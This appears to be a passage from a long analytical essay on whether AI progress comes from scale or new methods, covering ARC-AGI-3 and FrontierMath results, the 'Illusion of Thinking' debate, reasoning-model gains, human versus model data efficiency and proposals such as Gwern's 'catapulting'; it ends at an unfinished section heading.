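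OpenAI had already found that the harness mattered. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company says it was puzzled that Sol did so badly at these games when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics. Retaining Sol's reasoning and turning on compaction tripled its score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a shared set-up without company-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger jump for Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, but this is a vendor's unverified claim about its own harness.

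Much of the press, including The Next Web by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, so most of the gain came from a better model. The other 37 points came from software around the model. This software required no further training and made the runs cheaper, so the gain from it is a small example of an overhang. It also shows how easily a tester can mistake an awkward set-up for a missing ability, although ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions.

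Before the launch, ARC Prize had itself predicted that AI systems would need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. The prediction was specific, and it failed within about six months. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. However, the baseline represents a typical member of the public, not an expert, and the count excludes everything Astra learned before it saw the game.

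### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI, consists of very hard, unpublished problems. The first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version. It then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

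Progress between those dates was quick but uneven. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13%, at a time when all models together had solved only nine of the 48 problems. The later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. One of the problems came from the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who had worked on it for nearly 20 years and had thought of AI as just a "very advanced calculator". The News International's *AI cracks two-decade-old math problem, shocks mathematician* reports that GPT-5.4 solved it once in 11 attempts, and that Naskręcki called the solution "almost human". That success rate is far from reliable, but it was an early sign that the problem was within reach.

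OpenAI's role is an obvious reason for suspicion, because the company funded the benchmark and has the questions and answers for 28 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If OpenAI's models had learned the answers, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse on them, solving 25% compared with 55% of the held-out problems, though the difference is not statistically significant. Astra's score means it missed only about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all the held-out ones too.

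Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that in May 2026, a review using AI flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems across all four tiers. The scores before and after the correction therefore come from different tests, but the correction explains very little of the rise. Even if a third of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score of 5% would have been only about 7.5% on the rest.

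### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published the best-known argument that reasoning models had hit a wall. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, worried that models had seen the answers to standard mathematics tests, so they used puzzles whose size they could control:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves n discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
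- In checker jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row have to change sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In river crossing, n actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- In blocks world, the player rearranges stacks of blocks to match a target.

Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model got 25 attempts per puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero. As puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving the models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or checker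 jumping didn't help. They suggested that current approaches might be running into fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, and credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. Lawsen's best point was that the Apple team had given models impossible puzzles. The river crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the models were given zero for failing to find one.

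His argument about output length is weaker. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so the full answer for n discs takes about 10 × (2ⁿ − 1). Twelve discs need about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen need about 82,000, which is over the limit. But eight discs need only about 2,550, and most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. He also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran few trials, though, and the program is a textbook exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

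Shojaee and colleagues at Apple then dropped the impossible river crossings and every Hanoi puzzle with more than 12 discs, but kept their conclusion. They point out that in the eight-disc puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the models typically made their first wrong move at around move 40. The models also failed river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), independent researchers in Spain, found in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* that each side was right about one puzzle. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so the length of the answer could not be the problem. The model still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies working together did worse, often moving discs back and forth without making progress. But Gemini solved river crossings with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. The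 hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat for three, where very few routes work.

Later models got much further. In a test of long sequences of steps, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Because errors accumulate, small improvements in accuracy per step can produce gains this large. A model that never corrects a mistake can complete 69 steps about half the time if it is 99% accurate on each step, and about 6,900 if it is 99.99% accurate. The drop in reasoning effort that Shojaee and colleagues saw near the collapse doesn't seem to be universal. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro kept high accuracy on blocks world, and its reasoning grew in proportion to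 the length of the plan.

Accuracy still collapses when the problem is long enough and the model has no tools. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a puzzle around a hidden formula made of many small logical terms. The model gets the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must find the next term. To do so, it must work out and remove what the known terms contribute to each example. With 15 known terms, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Claude Opus 4.8 got 6. With 127 known terms, each got 3 out of 100.

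A constant error rate per term could explain those results without any special barrier. About half of the known terms are active in each example, so with 127 known terms the model has to evaluate roughly 2,000 terms. If one error made the whole answer wrong, a 3% success rate would mean an error rate of about 0.17% per term. At that rate, the model would succeed about 66% of the time with 15 known terms and almost never with 255, which roughly fits the observed scores.

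When the models could write and run code, Sol solved all 50 of its 127-term problems and Opus solved 49 of 50. Running the code was essential. Just after solving one step with a working program, two smaller models did no better than chance on the next step when they could see the program but not run it.

Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools on purpose, comparing them to software in an exam on solving integrals by hand. Excluding tools makes sense for studying what happens inside a model, but it matters less to whether today's approach needs replacing, because companies already give their models tools. On that question, the Apple results now look like evidence of how accurately early-2025 models carried out long calculations, rather than evidence of a limit.

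### Reasoning models as a new method

Companies kept adding compute throughout this period, but they also changed how they train models. To make a reasoning model, developers start with an ordinary language model and have it write out its working on problems with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to use the kinds of working that led to correct answers. The trained model writes far more before it answers, so some of its improvement comes from the extra compute it uses when answering.

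In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning models, meaning how many times more pretraining compute an earlier model would need to match their test scores. They used a curve that relates pretraining compute to test scores within a family of models. OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, showed a gain of about 9 times over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Estimates across several tests and pairs of models, including two versions of Claude, ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

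Compute budgets growing 4.1-fold a year take about 20 months to grow tenfold. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were built on. If they are right, reasoning models are one of the best recent examples of a method outpacing scale. The saving applies only to training, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's "extended thinking" multiplied its output by 10 to 20, making each answer more expensive. From the Claude models, Ho and Berg infer that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally, which would mean each gave a roughly 3-fold gain.

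They call all of this highly uncertain. They had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from, and other improvements to training could have affected the curve. They also suggest that the gain may be larger than the transformer's on these tests. Their estimate exceeds the historical estimate of 7-fold for the transformer, but not the gain of more than 1,000-fold at large budgets implied by curves fitted to experiments with old and new architectures.

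The reasoning models' gain doesn't seem to come only from writing more. Shojaee and colleagues gave ordinary models repeated attempts until they had used as many tokens as the reasoning models. The ordinary models caught up on MATH-500, an older mathematics test, but the reasoning models stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and on medium-sized puzzles.

Broader measures of progress sped up at around the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, or roughly 90% faster. This resembles the speed-up that Ho and colleagues found, and both began too early for reasoning models to have started them. The testing organisation METR measures how long a task a model can complete. Progress on that measure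 sped up by 40% in October 2024, which fits the release of reasoning models better.

The new method also seems to have replaced some scaling for a time. In a September 2025 essay on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Yafah Edelman and three co-authors judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model. They expected this to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more.

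Companies usually spend more on a method after it succeeds. Reasoning training, for example, began as a cheap addition, and then companies started spending heavily on it. By the time of Astra, progress from new methods was hard to separate from progress from scaling. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which doesn't show how much each kind of progress contributed. *The Price of Progress* also reports that much of the recent improvement on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run.

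The failed predictions therefore don't settle the argument in favour of scale. Someone who said in early 2024 that language models needed a new idea to get good at mathematics could fairly claim to have been right. The idea was a new stage of training on top of a transformer, and it arrived within months.

### Passing a test and having a general ability

Once models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can no longer measure further progress, and their scores can be misleading about how much progress remains to be made. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none. Solving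 even two of these problems is impressive, but 3% is far below 97.6%.

Announcements of solved problems are even harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained that companies publish their successes but not their failures, and often leave out the cost and how much human experts helped. It can also be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

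A list of things models haven't done can make them look more limited than they are, because sometimes nobody has asked them the right question. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an early version of Astra had solved ten open mathematics problems, using tokens that would have cost roughly $2,000 at Sol's prices. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the older models Sol and Claude Fable 5 then proved one of the same results in ordinary chat sessions. thezvi calls this a "mathematical proofs overhang", which is different from an overhang of undiscovered training methods.

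Benchmarks also favour tasks that developers know how to train for. Ho and Berg point out that most benchmark tasks have a definite answer that a program can check, and reasoning training works best on exactly those tasks. Reasoning models showed essentially no gain on about 10% of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined, including tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Success in mathematics and programming may be a poor guide to performance on work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

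ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra to be AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It calls the model meaningful progress towards generalisation, but notes that its own games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. Chollet reviewed that statement before publication, so it is probably close to his own view. ARC Prize is now considering how to test whether AI systems can innovate in open-ended ways and improve themselves.

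In September 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported. Marcus has long argued that neural networks lack reliable machinery for manipulating symbols, and Shojaee and colleagues cite his book *The Algebraic Mind* when they discuss why models fail to follow an algorithm. Some newer results partly support him. Koplow and colleagues found that models became reliable on long problems only when they could run code. Astra built maze solvers and search algorithms when it was allowed to write programs during ARC Prize's games. However, Astra wrote those programs itself, so supplying the missing machinery didn't require replacing the neural network.

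## The comparison with human learning

A model like Astra can solve research-level mathematics problems, but only after training on far more text than any mathematician could read in a lifetime. Benchmarks don't measure how much experience a system needed, only what it can do once trained. People still seem far more sample-efficient, meaning that they need much less data to reach a given level of skill. This gap is probably the most intuitive argument that much better learning methods exist.

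The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates how much more data AI models use than people do. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million by adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 to 100 trillion tokens, the model gets 50,000 to 500,000 times as much language. Patel finds a similar gap in physical skills. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier experience count as training.

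### The brain as an existence proof

Byrnes argues that the brain runs a much better and fairly simple algorithm. In his view, the cortex (the brain's outer layer) is more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units that start out with random connections. Its design has to fit in the genome, and people used that same design, unmodified, to invent farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of how the cortex works, and no simulation based on them comes close to doing what the cortex does. Byrnes concludes that there is a compact learning algorithm still to be discovered and that language models don't have it.

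Byrnes also thinks human-level AGI would be extremely cheap to run. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a LessWrong post that disputes his conclusions, quotes his guess that it would need only "one consumer gaming GPU", even for training from scratch. If so, the speed-and-cost claim would be right about cost by an enormous margin. But his guess doesn't follow from the data gap, because a brain might learn from few words by doing a great deal of computation on each one. In the comments, Byrnes says he based his low estimate mainly on trying to work out how much computing the brain does, and only slightly on its sample efficiency.

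In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that researchers have proposed learning rules that the brain could plausibly use since 1949. None has clearly beaten backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each parameter should change. These rules have to work with slow, noisy cells that can't easily share information across the brain. Chips don't have those constraints, so the brain's advantage may come from something other than its learning rule.

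### How much data an infinitely large model would save

The simplest explanation of the gap is that brains are bigger. Larger models learn more from each token, and the brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. Patel replies that even an infinitely large model would still need about a tenth as much data. We can easily check this with the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ.

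An infinitely large model has no penalty for size. It can therefore match a finite model's loss with a smaller dataset, D′, whose data penalty equals both of the finite model's penalties together:

B/D′ᵇ = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Dividing by B/Dᵇ and solving for the saving gives

D/D′ = (1 + (A/Nᵃ)/(B/Dᵇ))^(1/b)

Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its size penalty is 0.0815 and its data penalty is 0.0752. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could match Chinchilla's loss with fewer tokens. The reduction is a factor of (1 + 1.084)^(1/0.3658), or about 7.4, which still leaves about 190 billion tokens. With the original constants, the factor is only 4.4.

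Patel starts from a model that makes the best use of its compute, for which the saving is the same at every scale. Compute is proportional to N × D, and the best split between N and D makes a·A/Nᵃ equal to b·B/Dᵇ. The ratio of the two penalties is then b/a, so the saving is (1 + b/a)^(1/b), which is 7.1-fold with the corrected constants and 8.5-fold with the original ones. Patel's figure is a little high, but the difference hardly matters compared with a gap of at least 50,000-fold.

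A brain-sized model would save even less. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* compares the brain with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which is rumoured to have 10 trillion parameters. If one synapse counts as one parameter, the brain is 15 times larger. By the same formula, making a compute-optimal model 15 times larger reduces the data it needs by a factor of about 3.9. Counting each synapse as thousands of parameters wouldn't increase the saving much, because it can't exceed the infinite model's.

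This is a strong argument that adding parameters to models trained in the usual way won't close the gap. The argument is weaker for large models trained differently, because a different training method could change the constants. Matching the loss is also an odd way to compare models with people. Gwern points out that even GPT-2 appears to predict the next token better than humans do. A person who has read 200 million words is better than a small language model at many things, but probably not at next-token prediction, which is what the formula measures. The calculation therefore can't show how much a brain-like method would help.

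### Evolution, the senses and earlier experience

Another common objection is that evolution did the pretraining, so a baby starts with the results of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a network starts with random numbers. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, because 3 billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 0.75 gigabytes. He thinks evolution did something closer to choosing good training settings and loss functions, and that most of the learning still happens within a lifetime.

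The genome is small, but it could still encode useful tendencies such as curiosity, since a short program can have large effects. Agents with built-in rewards for novelty eventually beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari benchmark, including some where earlier agents had made almost no progress. But if evolution gave humans a good set of rewards and learning rules, those are themselves a better method, which supports the existence claim. The objection is then mainly about how hard such a method is to find, because evolution needed an enormous search.

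Patel also argues that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each additional skill. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples for a single kind of office work, even though the model has already been trained on much of the internet. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language.

Others object that word counts leave out what people see and hear. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that the eyes send about 12 million bits of distinct information a second. At that rate, a 12-year-old has received 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits through sight alone over 200 million waking seconds, or 600 trillion tokens at the post's rate of 4 bits per token. That is about 15 times the information in a text collection of 40 trillion tokens. It is also thousands of times Patel's estimate of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens,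 which covers all the senses up to adulthood.

The two estimates differ so much mainly because they treat repetition differently. Someone looking at a screen for an hour receives a huge number of bits from a scene that barely changes, and Gwern thinks most images can be reduced to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. People with sensory disabilities provide better evidence than either estimate. Byrnes thinks more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly require sight. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. The volume of sensory data therefore seems to explain little of the gap.

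Earlier experience explains more, at least for comparisons of single skills. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who altered a simple platform game to remove the visual cues people use to recognize ladders, enemies and keys. Hiding the main cues raised the time people needed to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Much of what looked like fast learning was knowledge the players already had. Similarly, a teenager's 20 hours of driving practice come after years of learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do.

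Byrnes accepts this but thinks it misses his point. He imagines giving an AI system the equivalent of 18 years of games, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving. He argues that if any known algorithm could learn to drive that way, somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. The post's author replies that such a system might be too big for a car's computer, and gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of an existing game-playing agent could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Nobody has run that experiment, so it is hard to tell whether driving needs a new algorithm or a much bigger model.

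### Learning from the prompt and from imagination

A trained language model can pick up a new skill from its prompt without any change to its parameters, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, it can often use unfamiliar software correctly after reading the documentation once. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* considers this a fairer comparison with an adult, because both learners start with a lot of knowledge. Gwern agrees that networks do about as well as people in many comparisons of this kind, including learning an obscure language from a book.

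These examples show that standard training can produce an efficient learner, but they don't show that the training itself is efficient. A model develops the ability to learn from a prompt only after processing an enormous amount of text, and it normally loses what it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends.

A reinforcement-learning agent can save data more directly by learning to predict the results of its actions and then practising on those predictions. EfficientZero V2, the agent that the post's author would enlarge for driving, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 1.29 on a scale where 1 is the human score, and it beat people at 15 games. It did very badly at some others, scoring 100 in the detective game Private Eye, where people score about 70,000. Games like that reward long, purposeful exploration, and a person starts with a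 good idea of what is worth exploring.

Byrnes doubts that imagined practice makes machines more like people. The game-playing program AlphaZero trained on about 40 million games against itself. If only 100 of them had been real and the program had imagined the rest, he would still consider 40 million the important number. A person who imagines a game of chess has to stop paying attention to the outside world, so imagining uses some of the same limited time as real experience.

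The post concludes that most known ways to save data use more compute per example. It estimates that training an AGI will take at least 1,000 times as much compute as the best consumer chip could provide. On this view, better methods can close much of the data gap, but scale will still be necessary. The strongest form of the overhang claim requires a method that saves both data and compute.

A few techniques do seem to save both compute and data. The post describes work by Lee and colleagues (2026), who trained a network on patterns generated by simple random rules before training it on language. Using about 160 million tokens of these patterns made the later training 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and worked better than using ten times as many tokens of ordinary web text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) points out that earlier studies of this technique had not explicitly compared it with alternatives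 at equal compute under both scarce and plentiful text.

### Continual learning

People go on learning at work, but a language model's parameters usually stay fixed once a company releases it. Continual learning means updating a system from its own experience while it is in use, without losing what it already knew. A model can imitate this by keeping notes or a long prompt. The summaries that raised Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 worked roughly this way. However, notes can only help a model use abilities it already has, while a surgeon develops new skills over ten years of practice that notes alone could not provide.

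The obvious solution is to keep training the model on whatever it encounters, but new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, and a single working day provides few examples and little clear feedback. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests that in fields where nobody can easily check or simulate the results, a solution will probably need both a learned model of the world in which the system can practise and a way of compressing the contents of its prompt into its parameters. Versions of both exist for narrow tasks, but nobody has shown them working across everything a language model does. Byrnes goes further and counts continual learning among the signs that the brain is a different kind of system from a very large language model.

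Gwern sees less need for a new mechanism. He argues that ordinary training steps already work for continual learning, and that a technique called dynamic evaluation applies them to new text as the model reads it. This can make a small model perform like a much larger one, or like one with more relevant text in its prompt. For a hard problem, he suggests repeating the process many times so that the model changes gradually as it works.

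How much this matters commercially depends on the job. Patel points out that a company can afford to teach a model very inefficiently because it pays once and then uses the result in billions of sessions. That works for common tasks but less well for jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems, which he says include software engineering.

### Training on a child's supply of words

Researchers have also tried to narrow the data gap directly. In the yearly BabyLM Challenge, entrants train language models on about as much language as a child hears. Its organisers write in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that models usually need hundreds of times more language than a person meets in a lifetime. The main tracks allow 10 million or 100 million words and, under recent rules, ten passes through them. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules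 don't limit compute, which makes the competition a useful test of data efficiency alone.

Entries that used more compute tended to do better, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024). No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baselines. Giving models simpler material first, as a parent might with a child, has also helped little. The 2025 competition added a track in which a model learns by interacting with a teacher (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 3*, 2025). The competition has produced useful small models, but none that comes close to a child's ability to learn.

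Other studies express their gains as a multiple of data. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) sets out this measure, which works like the compute-equivalent gain but with data in place of compute.

Konwoo Kim and three colleagues at Stanford, whose *Pre-training under infinite compute* reported the 5.17-fold saving mentioned earlier, relied partly on weight decay, which continually shrinks a network's parameters, at up to 30 times the usual strength. Ordinary models eventually got worse as they grew, but with this change the loss fell steadily with size:

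L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

where N is in billions of parameters. An infinitely large model would reach 3.43.

Training several smaller models and averaging their predictions worked better. With enough models of 300 million parameters each, the loss should approach 3.27. One possible reason is that each model learns different features of the same text, so together they capture more than any one of them does. The full saving came from combining this with larger models. Most of the improvement can be kept without running many models, since a single 300-million-parameter model trained to imitate eight of them kept 83% of it. On a collection of mathematical text, the method did better with 4 billion tokens than standard training did with 73 billion.

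In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain with a 1.8-billion-parameter model and 100 million tokens. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate and save a copy of the model at the end of each cycle. Each copy also learns from the predictions of the previous one, and a final step sets each copy's weight in the combined prediction. After 960 passes through the text, the combined model matched the loss that a standard recipe would reach with about 12.9 times as much data. Its average score on three simple benchmarks corresponded to a 16-fold saving in data. The benchmark figure is shaky because small differences in score produce large differences in the data estimate. On one benchmark, the estimated saving fell from 17-fold to 14.7-fold with longer training.

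Saving data this way takes much more compute. Making 960 passes through 100 million tokens would take about 74 times as much compute as the standard recipe, if that recipe used a model of the same size and read its 1.29 billion tokens once. The extra compute could still be worthwhile since, according to an estimate cited by Kim and colleagues, the supply of web text grows only about 3% a year, far more slowly than compute budgets.

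Researchers don't know whether such large savings would hold at frontier scale. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that extra compute becomes a worse substitute for data as models and datasets grow, but it tested repeating and paraphrasing text, not averaging models. Even if the 12.9-fold gain held, it would only reduce a 50,000-fold gap to about 4,000-fold.

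The shape of the scaling curve is just as important. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* gives the loss of the standard recipe with unlimited compute as 1.30/D^0.23 + 1.89, where D is presumably in billions of tokens. The improved recipes of Kim and colleagues have similar exponents and limits, so they save a roughly constant share of the data. Halving the part of the loss above 1.89 still takes about 20 times as much text. Patel thinks humans are on a different scaling curve altogether, which none of these methods seems to match.

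### Gwern's "catapulting" proposal

Gwern suggests that familiar components might be enough to reach a different curve. His proposal builds on "grokking", which researchers discovered in small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones. If training continues long enough, it sometimes starts to get new ones right, because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general rule.

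He thinks ordinary training stops language models at the memorising stage. They quickly find a mixture of memorised facts and shortcuts that predicts text well, and small training steps then keep them close to it. To move them past this stage, he proposes training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of text. The learning rate would repeatedly rise very high, to "catapult" the network out of its current solution, and then fall so that it can settle into a new one. This should dislodge the network more easily from solutions based on precise memorised details than from general rules, because many more parameter settings produce general rules.

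The network might have 100 trillion parameters and train on about 100 million words. One pass through that text would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, or about 13% of the compute used for Chinchilla. A thousand passes would take 8 × 10²⁵. Memory is a more immediate obstacle. At two bytes each, the parameters alone would fill 200 terabytes, and training needs several times more. The training steps also must run one after another, so a very large cluster of chips would help less than it does now.

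If Gwern is right, such a model would know fewer facts than today's models but generalise much better. It would look like a failure for most of its training and then improve suddenly at many skills. It should also resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network but not a person. He thinks the same mechanism might explain why people forget so much and why children develop in stages.

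Gwern proposes some tests that need much less compute. A researcher could set aside the hardest 0.1% of arithmetic problems, train small models with and without catapulting, and compare how quickly their errors on those problems fall with scale. A faster fall with catapulting would support the idea even if the catapulted models were worse on average. The researcher could then look inside the network for a genuine arithmetic procedure. The researcher could also train a small image classifier with catapulting and check whether it resists adversarial examples.

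Gwern says there is essentially no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters, or on cyclical learning rates in large ones. Mandal and colleagues ran the closest experiment here, using cyclical learning rates, strong weight decay and a model large for its data. They did not present it as a test of catapulting, and they measured loss on ordinary text and scores on easy benchmarks, where Gwern expects little benefit. Their model had about 18 parameters per token, while Gwern's would have nearly a million.

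The results of Kim and colleagues count somewhat against Gwern. Their formula puts a model with 1.4 billion parameters within 0.04 of the loss of an infinitely large one, so 100 trillion parameters would bring almost no gain. Gwern could reply that they used a conventional learning-rate schedule and measured the wrong thing. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how hard the full proposal would be to refute, since its supporters could always say that a failed large run had stopped too early or used the wrong benchmark. The arithmetic test avoids much of this problem because its measurement is fixed in advance and it needs only small models.

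## What it takes to find and prove a new method

Gwern's full proposal, which makes a thousand passes through the text, would take more than 100 times the compute used to train Chinchilla. If a new method needs a test of that size to show whether it works, it can't be a way around scaling, because its inventors would need that much compute first. The speed-and-cost claim therefore depends on how much compute a discovery takes, and on whether more or better researchers could make up for less compute.

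### Methods that look useless in small models

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* sorts well-known inventions into "compute-independent" ones, which give similar gains at every scale, and "compute-dependent" ones, which may do nothing or even hurt performance until compute is high. It estimates most of the gains from published results. In English-to-German translation, for example, the original transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as the best earlier system, which used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, so the gain was about 23-fold. In English-to-French translation, a larger transformer roughly matched a group of older models that had used about 50 times as much compute.

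The team also ran its own test on small versions of GPT-2, with 50 and 110 million parameters. It trained each for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of a full run, and counted how many steps a modified model needed to match the unmodified one's final loss. The modifications included sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored keys and values, and rotary embeddings, which encode the order of the tokens by rotating vectors.

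| Invention | Class | Gain from published results | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Dependent | 20 to 50 | not tested | not tested |
| Mixture-of-experts | Dependent | 7 to 11 | not tested | not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
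| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Last three together | Independent | none given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A gain below 1 means the invention wasted compute. Multi-query attention gives no gain in training, but it made one part of a translation model run about 12 times faster.

The experiment supports the classification only weakly. The larger model is only about twice the size of the smaller one, and neither compute-dependent method showed a clear gain at either size. The "independent" methods also depended on scale, since their combined gain fell by almost half. The results table seems to contain an error too. At the larger size, sparse attention finished with a loss of 3.418 and the unmodified model with 3.542, so by the team's definition the gain should be above 1. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from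 harmful to helpful within an experiment that used very little compute.

Drawing on this work in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, co-author Josephson (2025) credits compute-dependent inventions with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain and infers that access to large-scale compute is a major advantage in research. He doesn't show how he gets 99%. Multiplying the paper's estimates gives gains of 670- to 3,850-fold for the compute-dependent inventions and 2.8-fold for the others, which puts the compute-dependent share at 86–89% on a logarithmic scale.

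Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is enough to reveal many compute-dependent effects. Both may be right, because a method can give most of its benefit at large scale and still show some of it in a much smaller test. The compute needed to find the method then depends on the size of the smaller test.

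### The compute behind 36 inventions

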